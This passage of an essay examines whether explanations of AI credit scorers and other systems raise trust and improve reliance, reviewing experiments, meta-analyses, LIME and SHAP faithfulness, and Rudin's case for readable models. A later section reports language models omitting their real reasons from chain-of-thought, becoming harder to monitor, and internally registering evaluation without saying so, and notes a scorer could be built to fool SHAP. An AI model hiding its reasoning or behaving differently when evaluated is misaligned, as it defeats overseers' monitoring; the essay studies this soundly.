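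Such complaints matter more in lending than Buijsman's general argument suggests. Because the bank seldom learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, their complaints are one of its few sources of evidence about wrongful refusals. If the bank doesn't give reasons for a refusal, it will receive fewer useful complaints.

The argument is less convincing about repairing the system. Buijsman hopes that developers who know why a system fails can fix the cause, but he concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking, since they can often do little except retrain it on different data. Some errors are also easy to diagnose without an explanation, such as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light.

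He also makes the larger concession that nobody can object to an opaque system based on its outcomes if it leads to better results despite these difficulties.

### The comparison with medical equipment

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They want thorough evaluation by default and think the need for explanation depends on the task. A program that speeds up scan reconstruction may not need explanation, while one that predicts complications might.

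They also think explanations can make testing more efficient. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. If an explanation shows that a model is medically implausible, developers can discard it before the trial. The bank may wait years to see whether borrowers repay, so it has a similar reason to examine its scorer early. An analyst who found that leaving the income field blank improved a score could fix the error before the bank lent any money.

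Their answer to the comparison with drugs is less successful. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users need to know how complex equipment can fail. Durán and Jongsma use medical scanners to support the opposite conclusion, noting that doctors take responsibility for using MRI machines without fully understanding how they work. The two observations are compatible, because a radiographer has to know when the machine produces bad images but does not have to explain each image. The comparison therefore supports teaching loan officers where the scorer tends to fail, which the bank can learn largely from testing, more than it supports explaining every score.

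### Keeping the score out of the refusal

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems but giving them a different job. In one of his examples, a health insurer automatically pays any claim that an AI system scores highly enough. An employee examines all other claims without help from the system. Anyone whose claim fails can ask that employee for the reasons.

The bank could automatically approve applications that the scorer rates as very safe and send the rest to officers who never see the score. Performance tests would justify the automatic approvals, and an officer could explain every refusal. This would also satisfy Robbins, since the bank would no longer use machine learning to refuse anyone.

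The arrangement has drawbacks for a lender. Officers would know that every file on their desks was one the scorer had declined to approve, which might make them suspicious of the applicants. The bank would also lose the scorer's help with the difficult files, where it may be most useful. Buijsman holds that people whose claims succeed have nothing to contest, but this is not true of a borrower whose loan carries a high interest rate set by the scorer.

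### Where the two sides still disagree

All these writers accept that a system needs evidence of performance. In their editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) accept points from both sides. They write that an accurate prediction may be hard to scrutinise, and that a persuasive explanation may be poor evidence that the prediction is dependable. They ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, a patient or an organisation to understand and do.

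Part of the remaining dispute is factual, and the bank could test it. It could use the same tested scorer in two groups of branches, give reasons to officers and applicants in only one group, and compare bad loans, wrongful refusals and successful complaints after a few years. If the branches that gave reasons did better, London would have no ground for objecting to the practice, since he opposes explanation only when it is put ahead of results.

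On the outcome-based view, the bank could stop giving the refused applicant reasons if doing so made no difference or made the decisions worse. Robbins would say that refusing her a loan calls for an explanation whichever branches had the better results, and so would those who think the bank owes her one.

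## Whether explanations raise trust

The substitution argument assumes that explainability produces trust. This could mean that explanations always raise trust, so that any applicant would trust the scorer more after reading the bank's reasons. It could also mean that they raise trust on average, even if some applicants end up trusting the scorer less, or that they raise it under certain conditions, which proponents would have to name. One sound experiment in which explanations lowered trust would refute the claim that they always raise it. Testing the claim about averages requires many studies, and testing the conditional claim requires experiments that vary the conditions.

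Visser and colleagues warn that researchers often write their own trust questionnaires, sometimes with only one question, without testing whether the answers measure trust. In the most common scale, five of the twelve items are about distrust. Researchers often reverse those scores and add them to the rest, although a later analysis suggested that trust and distrust are related but separate. If a letter made an applicant both more confident in the scorer and more suspicious of it, her total might not change.

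### Early experiments

MYCIN, one of the first AI programs to explain its reasoning to users, did so partly to inspire confidence. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) reviews later tests of explanations, which had mixed results. In one experiment on online shopping, explanations improved people's beliefs about a recommendation system's competence, benevolence and integrity. In another, people who learned why a program had recommended something were more likely to accept the recommendation, but did not trust the program more.

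Most of these experiments took place in laboratories or on invented shopping sites. Kizilcec instead studied students on an online course who had something at stake, because they needed good grades to earn a certificate. The students graded each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to three groups. One group of 39 saw only their grade. A second group of 34 also read a short account of how the algorithm corrected for bias. The remaining 30 saw their grade, read the same account, and saw the raw grades their peers had given them and how the algorithm had adjusted those grades.

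Each student had also graded their own essay, and Kizilcec treated students as disappointed if that grade was more than two points above the one they received. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What students saw | Disappointed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an account of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the account and the raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

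The amount of information had no detectable effect on trust across all students. Disappointed students had more trust when they saw the account of the procedure, but not when they also saw the raw grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused students or drew their attention back to a result they thought unfair.

A refused loan applicant is in a similar position to a disappointed student. If the result carries over to lending, a short account of how the bank assesses applications would raise her trust more than a page of factor weights. But the groups were small, and the trust score averaged four answers, one of which was about how well students understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score without raising trust. The explanation students received also said that the algorithm corrected for bias, which gave them a reason to trust the procedure as well as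 a description of it.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, found no effect on trust. They asked 199 people to study an algorithm that sorted graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Two of their four interfaces showed how an applicant's fifteen attributes added up to the decision, while the other two showed only the attributes and the result. Within each pair, one interface let people change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, and the other showed fixed profiles.

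Cheng and colleagues tested understanding with a quiz, which included predicting the algorithm's decisions. People did better if they could change the details or see how the attributes added up, but their trust did not depend on which interface they used or how well they understood the algorithm. This is some evidence against the idea that a loan officer comes to trust a scorer by understanding the reasons for its scores, although the participants were not making decisions or applying for anything themselves. Even the simplest interface showed twenty profiles with the algorithm's decisions, so the experiment mostly compared more detailed explanations with less detailed ones. It could also have missed a small effect, since the 199 participants were divided among the interfaces.

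Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found that a system's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did. Nonsensical explanations could reduce trust, and explanations that truthfully represented the model did not lead people to trust a bad system. The last finding is encouraging for anyone who wants people's trust to match how good a system is. It is less useful to a bank trying to win over applicants, who can't tell how accurate its scoring system is.

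*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* also found that making a model interpretable did not robustly improve trust in a prediction task. Telling people how the predictions had turned out had a larger and more reliable effect. However, the experiment may have measured reliance, which experimenters often call trust.

The survey by Visser and colleagues shows that results were mixed by 2023. Of the 41 papers it lists that measured self-reported trust, 23 found a positive effect, ten had mixed results, two were inconclusive, three found no effect and three found a negative one. Two of the negative results came from image classification and one from transport. These totals probably overstate the case for explanations, because some papers varied something else, such as the system's accuracy or how human it seemed. The count also gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

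### Explanations that say nothing

One of the 23 positive results comes from a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but carry no information. Visser and colleagues classify the effect on reported trust as "positive (but not fully desired)". The result should worry anyone who wants trust to be warranted, because it suggests that an explanation can raise trust without informing the user.

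The bank could write such an explanation: "We refused your application because your score was below the level we require." The sentence is true and contains the word "because", but the applicant learns almost nothing from it beyond the refusal itself. If it reassured her as much as a list of the real grounds would, the reassurance would come from being given a reason, whatever its content.

A bank that wanted only trust could then print the same sentence in every refusal letter and save the cost of finding out what determined each refusal. As with invented reasons, only a bank that wanted appropriate trust would have reason to object to this.

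Empty explanations also make other experiments harder to interpret. If researchers compare an explanation with no explanation and trust rises, they cannot tell whether people responded to its content or just its presence. Drug researchers deal with the same problem by giving the comparison group a placebo. A bank could similarly send some applicants the real reasons for its decision, some the empty sentence and some no explanation. If the real reasons raised trust no more than the empty sentence did, the bank would know that their content had not raised trust.

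### Ninety studies pooled together

A meta-analysis can estimate the size of an effect, which a count of positive and negative results doesn't show. For their meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis searched three databases for work published between 2017 and 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust. They found 1,305 studies and selected 90 that reported the statistics needed for the analysis.

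The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that goes along with variation in explainability:

*0.196² ≈ 0.04, or about 4 per cent.*

The other 96 per cent of the variation in trust is associated with other factors. If explainability and trust both follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people who find a system more explainable than average will also trust it more than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

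The narrow confidence interval describes only the average across all studies, and the bank needs to know what might happen in its own case. The results varied widely. A statistic called I-squared, which was 78 per cent, estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies and not chance. Another, tau-squared, gives the variance of the true effects and was 0.009. Its square root, about 0.095, is their standard deviation, so about 95 per cent of the true correlations should lie within this range:

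*0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or about 0.01 to 0.38.*

This calculation assumes that tau-squared is on the same scale as the correlations. Meta-analysts often use the transformed scale Fisher's z, and on that scale the range would be about 0.01 to 0.37. Either way, the relation could be almost absent in one setting and fairly strong in another. If the bank's case resembles a random draw from these studies, the correlation has roughly a one in seven chance of exceeding 0.3, the threshold above which Atf and Lewis would call it moderate.

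The paper's abstract calls the average correlation moderate, but the results section calls it weak, which is correct on the paper's own scale. The paper also gives two versions of this main result. The figures for the first version, a correlation of 0.196, are consistent with each other. The second version is a correlation of 0.194 with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210 and a Z-value of 7.68. Those figures cannot all be right, because a Z-value that low would imply an interval more than twice as wide. The two averages are almost identical, so the mistake hardly affects the conclusion.

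The kind of studies they included matters more, because only 60 of the 90 measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. The other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, which do not normally produce a correlation. It is unclear how Atf and Lewis combined the two kinds.

A correlation between explainability and trust does not show that adding an explanation would raise trust. An applicant who already likes her bank may rate its scoring system as both trustworthy and easy to understand, which would produce a correlation even if explanations had no effect. Trust may also depend on who built the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a carbon footprint calculator. The residents appreciated its detailed explanations, but they trusted it largely because researchers had built it rather than a company seeking profit, an advantage a bank can't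 gain by improving its explanations.

### Newer experiments that found gains

Several recent experiments report that adding explanations raised trust. The largest gain came in the setting closest to the bank's. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), people played a game in which AI systems advised them on loan applications. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of the most important factors, 3.87 with more detailed explanations and 4.22 when people could question the system.

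A gain of 1.24 points is large, but only 15 people took part, divided among the four conditions. With about four people in each group, the difference between no explanation and interactive explanations has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the observed gain. Sunny calls the study preliminary and the results exploratory.

Each participant in the game used one AI that was right about 90 per cent of the time and another that was right about 65 per cent of the time. People were more accepting of even the less accurate one if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. If larger studies confirmed this, explanations would be raising undeserved trust, contrary to what Papenmeier and colleagues found.

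*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample of 213 people. Participants adjusted the settings of an imaginary machine to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. An AI system recommended settings using Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good values by learning from earlier trials. Everyone first cooked three eggs with the recommendations alone, then three more with explanations presented as a chart, a set of rules or a sentence. The average trust score rose from 58.6 to 61.2, an increase of about a quarter of the standard deviation between people. The format of the explanations made no detectable difference.

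The explanations always came second, so participants had also had more practice by then. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29 to 54 per cent, and people may trust a system more when they are succeeding with it. The explanations also contained better advice. For an ostrich egg, for example, the system recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8, while the explanation gave a range of 0.6 to 0.7 to try. The correct value was 0.7. An applicant's refusal letter would not usually include a correction to the score it explains, so the bank should not expect a similar gain for the same reason.

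In August 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel ran a preregistered study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), in which they showed 128 people charts that researchers commonly use to explain AI models. The study covered seven systems, including one for credit risk. Each person saw all seven charts alone and all seven with a written explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. After each chart, participants rated on five-point scales how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction. With the written explanation, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26, from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older language model produced similar gains.

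Truss and colleagues then estimated how much of the gain in trust came with a gain in perceived understanding. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 points more trust. Multiplying these gives the part of the gain that runs through understanding:

*0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.24, out of a total gain of 0.255.*

The remaining gain was too small to distinguish from zero. People's sense that they understood therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect, although this does not prove that it caused the trust. Each person rated understanding and trust at the same time, and a generous mood might raise both ratings.

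The study also did not test people's understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding. Cheng and colleagues did test understanding and found that people who understood the algorithm better did not trust it more. The results may differ because trust depends more on feeling that one understands than on actually understanding. If so, a bank could raise applicants' trust with letters that only seem clear, and its trust survey would not reveal that applicants didn't understand them.

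Some of the gain in trust may not have come from the explanations. The researchers told the language model to mention any improvements in accuracy from the original studies. Its text about a system that finds faulty circuit boards stated that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. Readers therefore got evidence of performance as well as an explanation of the chart, and that evidence could have raised trust by itself, particularly if accuracy matters as much as Papenmeier and colleagues found.

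### Null results behind the averages

A second comparison in the same study is much less favourable to the hypothesis. People who see a chart both with and without text can compare the two and may guess what the researchers hope to find, so Truss and colleagues also compared only the first half of each person's session, when half the participants had seen text and half had not. Perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text, but trust was only 0.095 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval −0.126 to 0.315).

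Truss and colleagues argue that this analysis is less precise because it discards half the data, and that the interval still includes their main estimate of 0.26. Both points are correct, and among the 75 people who passed every attention check, the difference was 0.28 points, just short of statistical significance. The result therefore does not prove that the text had no effect. But this comparison matters most to the bank, because an applicant receives one letter and never sees the alternative.

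An average rise in trust can also include people whose trust fell. In the full experiment, trust rose for 56 per cent of participants, stayed the same for 23 per cent and fell for 20 per cent. Some of those falls are probably random variation in how people answer. Still, Truss and colleagues found substantial differences between individuals, with the largest gains among people who seldom used tools for explaining AI. Applicants probably have little experience with such tools, which is mildly encouraging for the bank. But the participants were not typical applicants, since 59 per cent said they used these tools at least weekly.

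### Which version of the hypothesis survives

Explanations do not always raise trust. In Kizilcec's study, students who were disappointed with their grade trusted the grading no more when they saw every figure than when they saw only the grade. Cheng and colleagues found that better explanations had no effect on trust, and three papers in the survey by Visser and colleagues report negative effects.

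Some evidence suggests that explanations raise trust on average. The pooled correlation is positive, positive results outnumber negative ones, and most of the recent experiments also show a positive effect. But the average effect appears to be small. In the best recent experiment, explanations raised trust by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the gain was smaller and uncertain when the researchers compared separate groups.

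The evidence best fits the view that explanations raise trust under certain conditions, although nobody has yet established what those conditions are. Explanations seem more likely to raise trust when the reader is disappointed with a result, feels that she understands the explanation and does not receive too much detail. The system also needs to seem to work. Each of these conditions rests on only one or two experiments, and some may not hold outside them, so a requirements engineer could use them as guesses to test.

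Even the conditional version is too weak to support the substitution argument, which requires a "make" link in the bank's goal model. The evidence supports a "help" link at most. It also comes from experiments on students, online volunteers and people playing games, and none of them measured the trust of people whom a real bank had just refused a loan.

The bank could run that experiment itself by giving reasons to a random selection of applicants and asking all applicants how much they trust the scorer. If answers on a five-point scale vary about as much as they did for Truss and colleagues, the bank would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of a quarter of a point, and about 1,300 in each to detect a gain of a tenth. A large lender could manage either, but the substitution argument was appealing partly because the bank would not have to measure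 trust.

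## Whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly

An explanation could raise a loan officer's trust in an AI credit scorer without improving her decisions, or even make them worse. Many people who ask for trust actually want appropriate reliance, where users follow the AI's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Studies of reported trust cannot show whether explanations achieve this, so researchers have to observe what people do with good and bad advice.

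### Measuring reliance

Suppose the bank tests loan officers on 200 past loans with known outcomes. The scorer's recommendation is right on 160 and wrong on 40. One group of officers decides all 200 with the recommendation alone, and a similar group also sees a panel of reasons. The table gives invented results for an average officer in each group.

| | No reasons: followed | No reasons: overridden | With reasons: followed | With reasons: overridden |
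|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations (160) | 136 | 24 | 152 | 8 |
| Wrong recommendations (40) | 26 | 14 | 34 | 6 |

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong predictions that a person accepts. Under-reliance can be measured in the same way:

*over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations*

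*under-reliance = right recommendations overridden / all right recommendations*

Without reasons, officers accept 26 of the 40 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 65 per cent, and reject 24 of the 160 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 15 per cent. With reasons, over-reliance rises to 85 per cent and under-reliance falls to 5 per cent. An officer can only grant or refuse, so overriding a wrong recommendation gives the right decision, and the number of right decisions therefore rises from 150 to 158.

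The officers became less selective with the panel, although a bank that looked only at that total would conclude that the panel works. Without reasons, they followed correct recommendations 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but with reasons the gap fell to 10 points. They made more correct decisions because they followed a fairly good scorer more often, and the bank would have had 160 correct decisions if they had followed it every time.

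Guessing also affects measured over-reliance. Someone who chooses between two options by tossing a coin will agree with about half of all wrong recommendations, so 50 per cent over-reliance can occur even if nobody defers to the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues used a task with four possible answers partly for this reason.

Making officers more suspicious in general would not solve the problem because, as Visser and colleagues point out, people who are less willing to rely on a system over-rely on it less but also reject good advice. They argue that people need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on a particular output. They report a recommendation from research on human-robot teams to show people examples of a machine's failures, its past performance and its limits, which a bank could do without explaining individual scores.

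### Experiments in which explanations encouraged over-reliance

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, watched seven primary care practitioners and a nurse practitioner, none of them specialists in balance disorders, diagnose fictional patients with these disorders. A prototype suggested diagnoses, and the researchers compared two versions that explained them differently. Fuller explanations of the facts behind a diagnosis increased trust but led to over-reliance, while less detailed ones made the clinicians question the system and rely too much on themselves. The system's stated confidence had only a slight effect on trust and reliance.

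The study had only eight participants, so it could suggest a problem but not measure its size. Its interviews are still useful to designers. The clinicians wanted help checking that a suggested disorder fitted the patient and comparing it with other possible diagnoses. A panel that lists only the reasons for refusing a loan gives a loan officer little help of that kind.

Larger studies often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight of them, including one on loan defaults, and found that in each the AI alone did better than people did, with or without its advice. Under those conditions, an explanation would improve people's results even if it only persuaded them to follow the AI, as in the invented figures for the bank.

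Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews, while unaided people in earlier trials had been right on 87 per cent of the beer reviews and 85 per cent of the book reviews. The third task used logic questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65 per cent and people 67 per cent. After screening, about 100 people completed each version of each task. People judging reviews earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90 per cent right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

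Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced a judgement. On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 per cent of the time. Those who saw the recommendation and confidence level were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlights were right 88 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations gave no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

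The explanations tended to help when the AI was right and to harm when it was wrong, which these averages do not show. Book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's choice raised accuracy by 5 per cent on the questions it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. If so, an explanation may help an officer when a score already looks wrong to her, but the errors that cost the bank most probably look reasonable.

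Explanations written or selected by a person did not solve the problem either. One of the researchers picked out the most telling phrases in each review by hand, and accuracy did not significantly improve. Yet on the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the best hand-picked explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. A team that judged the explanations by a satisfaction survey would have adopted an expensive feature without significantly improving accuracy.

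### When explanations are easy to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues think many of these disappointing results have to do with effort. People weigh the work of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. If checking an explanation takes about as long as doing the task alone, the explanation saves no time, and many people will accept the answer without checking. Explanations should therefore help most when a task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

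Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, and the researchers found in an unplanned analysis that accuracy also rose. The second experiment replaced the path with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information but were harder to follow, and they did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation.

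In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistake hard to miss. That group accepted none of the wrong answers, though it had only 15 people. When 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus, they also accepted fewer wrong answers at 50 cents a maze than at one cent.

These experiments show that explanations can sometimes reduce over-reliance. How far the results apply to lending depends on what a loan officer can check. A path through a maze proves that an exit is right, but a list of reasons can't prove that an applicant has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting. The officer can check whether the two missed payments belong to this applicant, and linking each reason to its source record would make that quick. She has no similar way to check whether the scorer gives missed payments too much weight. Explanations are therefore more likely to help her catch errors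 in the data than errors in the scoring rule.

The bank's incentives may also discourage officers from checking scores. An officer whose manager questions every override has to spend time defending each one, but she faces few consequences for following a bad score. Changing that policy might reduce over-reliance more than redesigning the panel would.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's explanation, for example by delaying it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more good advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so using a trust survey to choose between versions would have led to the wrong choice.

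### More recent work

Later research has mostly refined these findings. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023) compared four types of explanation in clinical decision support. People found two of the types easier to understand, but explanations in general could still lead to over-reliance. The few successful explanations that Buijsman cites were designed to make answers easier to check, as the highlighted paths in the mazes were.

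*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* notes that even technically sound explanations can lead to over-reliance, and that newcomers to AI and people working under mental strain are more vulnerable to it. People who lack the time or ability to study the content of a message judge it by quick cues. An officer with forty files waiting may judge an AI's recommendation by whether it comes with a tidy list of reasons, whatever the list contains.

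Explanations by language models raise the same concern, because these models write persuasively about almost anything. Truss and colleagues (2026) found that people gave higher ratings of trust and understanding when a language model explained charts, but these ratings don't measure whether readers would act more wisely. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Melo also warns that if one AI agent checks another built on the same model, both may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

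Melo proposes recording how long people take to reach an informed judgement about an AI's suggestion. A very short time may mean they are accepting it without review, and a very long time may mean they cannot follow it. Melo has no measurements yet, but a bank could try this cheaply. If reading the panel of reasons takes 30 seconds and officers approve most scores within ten, they are probably not using the reasons.

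### Whether an explanation is true of the system

In the maze experiments, wrong answers were easy to spot because the researchers drew a path through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Explanation tools for real systems don't guarantee that errors will be this visible. An explanation can be unfaithful if it includes something that made no difference to the output or omits something that did.

LIME, the tool that produced the automatic highlights for Bansal and colleagues, works after the fact. To explain one refusal, it would invent many applicants who resemble the real one, run the scorer on each, and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula *g* should match the scorer *f* as closely as possible, especially for the invented applicants *z* who are most similar to her. Apart from a penalty for complicated formulas, LIME therefore makes this sum as small as it can:

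*Σ similarity(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²*

The reasons in the letter would come from *g*, even though *f* produced the refusal. If the scorer's estimate jumps when debts pass half of income, a straight-line formula will show a gradual change across debt levels that the scorer treats alike. The result also depends on which applicants the tool happens to generate and how similar they must be to count, so two runs can give the same person different reasons.

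SHAP, another popular method, divides an output among the inputs. It adds the applicant's details one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each detail the average change it causes. Suppose the scorer puts the risk at 30 per cent for people who have both heavy debts and a certain postcode, and at 10 per cent for everyone else. An applicant has both. Her debts change nothing if SHAP adds them before her postcode and add 20 points if it adds them afterwards:

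*share for debts = (0 + 20) / 2 = 10 points*

Her postcode gets the other 10 points. The arithmetic is correct, but a letter saying that her debts account for 10 points would mislead her, because paying them off would remove all 20.

SHAP must also fill in the details it has not yet added. One version uses values that usually accompany the known ones. If richer people live in certain postcodes, SHAP can then attribute part of a score to income even if the scorer never uses income. Another version chooses values without regard to the known ones, so it tests the scorer on improbable combinations, for which the scorer may behave erratically. A dishonest developer could hide a scorer's use of postcodes by making it detect these artificial applicants and ignore postcodes only for them.

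People often judge an explanation by whether it sounds sensible, but a sensible-sounding explanation may not describe anything real. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to track the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem. Several kinds of method, including the kind that LIME and SHAP belong to, can produce plausible explanations of untrained neural networks, whose settings are still random.

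Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. The bank could apply this by training a second scorer on records in which it has randomly shuffled who repaid. If officers find the reasons given for that scorer's outputs as sensible as those given for the real scorer's, their approval is not evidence that the explanations reflect how the real scorer works. Analysts could also check for omissions by changing details that a letter does not mention. If changing the postcode changes the score, for example, the letter has left out a real reason for the score.

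### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid these problems by not explaining opaque models in important decisions at all. Rudin argued in 2019 for models that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points table. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A separate explanation cannot match an opaque model completely. If it did, the explanation could replace the model.
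2. The explanation will therefore be wrong in some cases, and its reader will not know which.
3. In decisions with high stakes, people should not accept such errors if they can avoid them.
4. Where the inputs have clear meanings, as debts and missed payments do, developers can often build a readable model that is about as accurate as an opaque one.
5. Where they can, they should use the readable model.

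The second step is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. An explanation such as "The scorer would have approved you without the missed payments" can be exactly true even though it explains little about the rest of the model, and analysts can check it by rerunning the scorer. The step applies better to tools such as LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one.

The fourth step conflicts with the common belief that readable models are less accurate. The bank would have to test that belief on its own past loans. If the readable model were one percentage point less accurate, it would make about 200 more wrong decisions in every 20,000, which London would count heavily against it. If the difference were close to zero, the bank would have little reason to prefer a model that needs a second program to explain it.

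A readable model does not guarantee that people will rely on it correctly. The written directions in the maze experiments were accurate but did not reduce over-reliance, because they took too much effort to follow. A points table with 300 lines would be faithful, since it is the model, but no officer would work through it for each file. Rudin's proposal also offers little to organisations that use large language models, because nobody has a readable model that can do the same work.

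### Language models and the state of interpretability

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. To test whether this text matches what drives the answer, researchers can add a hint to a question and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In such work, researchers have generally found that written reasoning is often informative, particularly on complex tasks, but sometimes omits what changed the answer.

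Newer models may be making this worse, because a model that can work out an answer internally has less need to write down its real reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

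Interpretability researchers instead study a model's internal activity. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to explain the mechanisms inside neural networks in full, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026 the team announced that it was concentrating on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) had described a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

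Lindsey reports more progress in translating internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of a language model. One copy turns a set of internal numbers, called an activation, into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

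The method helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being evaluated but did not write this, and the researchers confirmed these by independent methods. They acknowledge, however, that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The two copies could in principle come to use a phrase as a private code for something other than its ordinary meaning. According to Lindsey, monitors that Anthropic runs in production already use tools that turn activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

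Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic about understanding networks directly. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable, and has the working hypothesis that the same holds widely. Even if the hypothesis is right, knowing what each neuron responds to only partly explains why a network refused a particular applicant.

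For a bank, the most immediate risk is probably that refusal letters written by a language model may not give the real reasons for the refusal. If the model is given only the applicant's file and score, it has no access to how the scorer produced the score, so it can only write fluently about what usually counts against people. The letter could be faithful to the scorer only if the bank also supplied tested reasons for the score and checked that the text kept to them.

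### If an explanation can be convincing and false

A bank that wants only trust has no reason to avoid false explanations that nobody detects, but the experiments on reliance suggest that explanations can do harm that a trust survey would miss. In the invented bank example, officers who saw reasons followed eight more wrong recommendations out of 40, and some of those could be loans that go bad. Anyone who wants appropriate trust needs evidence that explanations help people separate good outputs from bad ones, and the results on that are much weaker than those for reported trust.

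If explanations are supposed to give people good grounds for judging a system, they have to be faithful to it and also help people make decisions, and an explanation can do one without the other. A faithful explanation can take too much work to use, like the written maze directions. An unfaithful one might still improve decisions by alarming officers into looking harder at a poor scorer, but it would not give them good grounds for what they came to believe about it.

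People who think the bank owes applicants its reasons have the strongest reason to accept Rudin's conclusion, even if it means some loss of accuracy, because a false reason does not even partly meet that obligation. If the bank cannot establish why its scorer refused an applicant, it would treat her better by admitting this and having an officer make a new decision than by sending her a plausible guess.

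Critics who put tested performance first can cite most of these experiments as support, although some explanations might still pass a trial that measures the loan officers' final decisions. A false explanation that led to better loans would also pass if outcomes are all that count. Critics who find that unacceptable need a reason other than outcomes for wanting explanations to be true.

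## What the law requires to be explained

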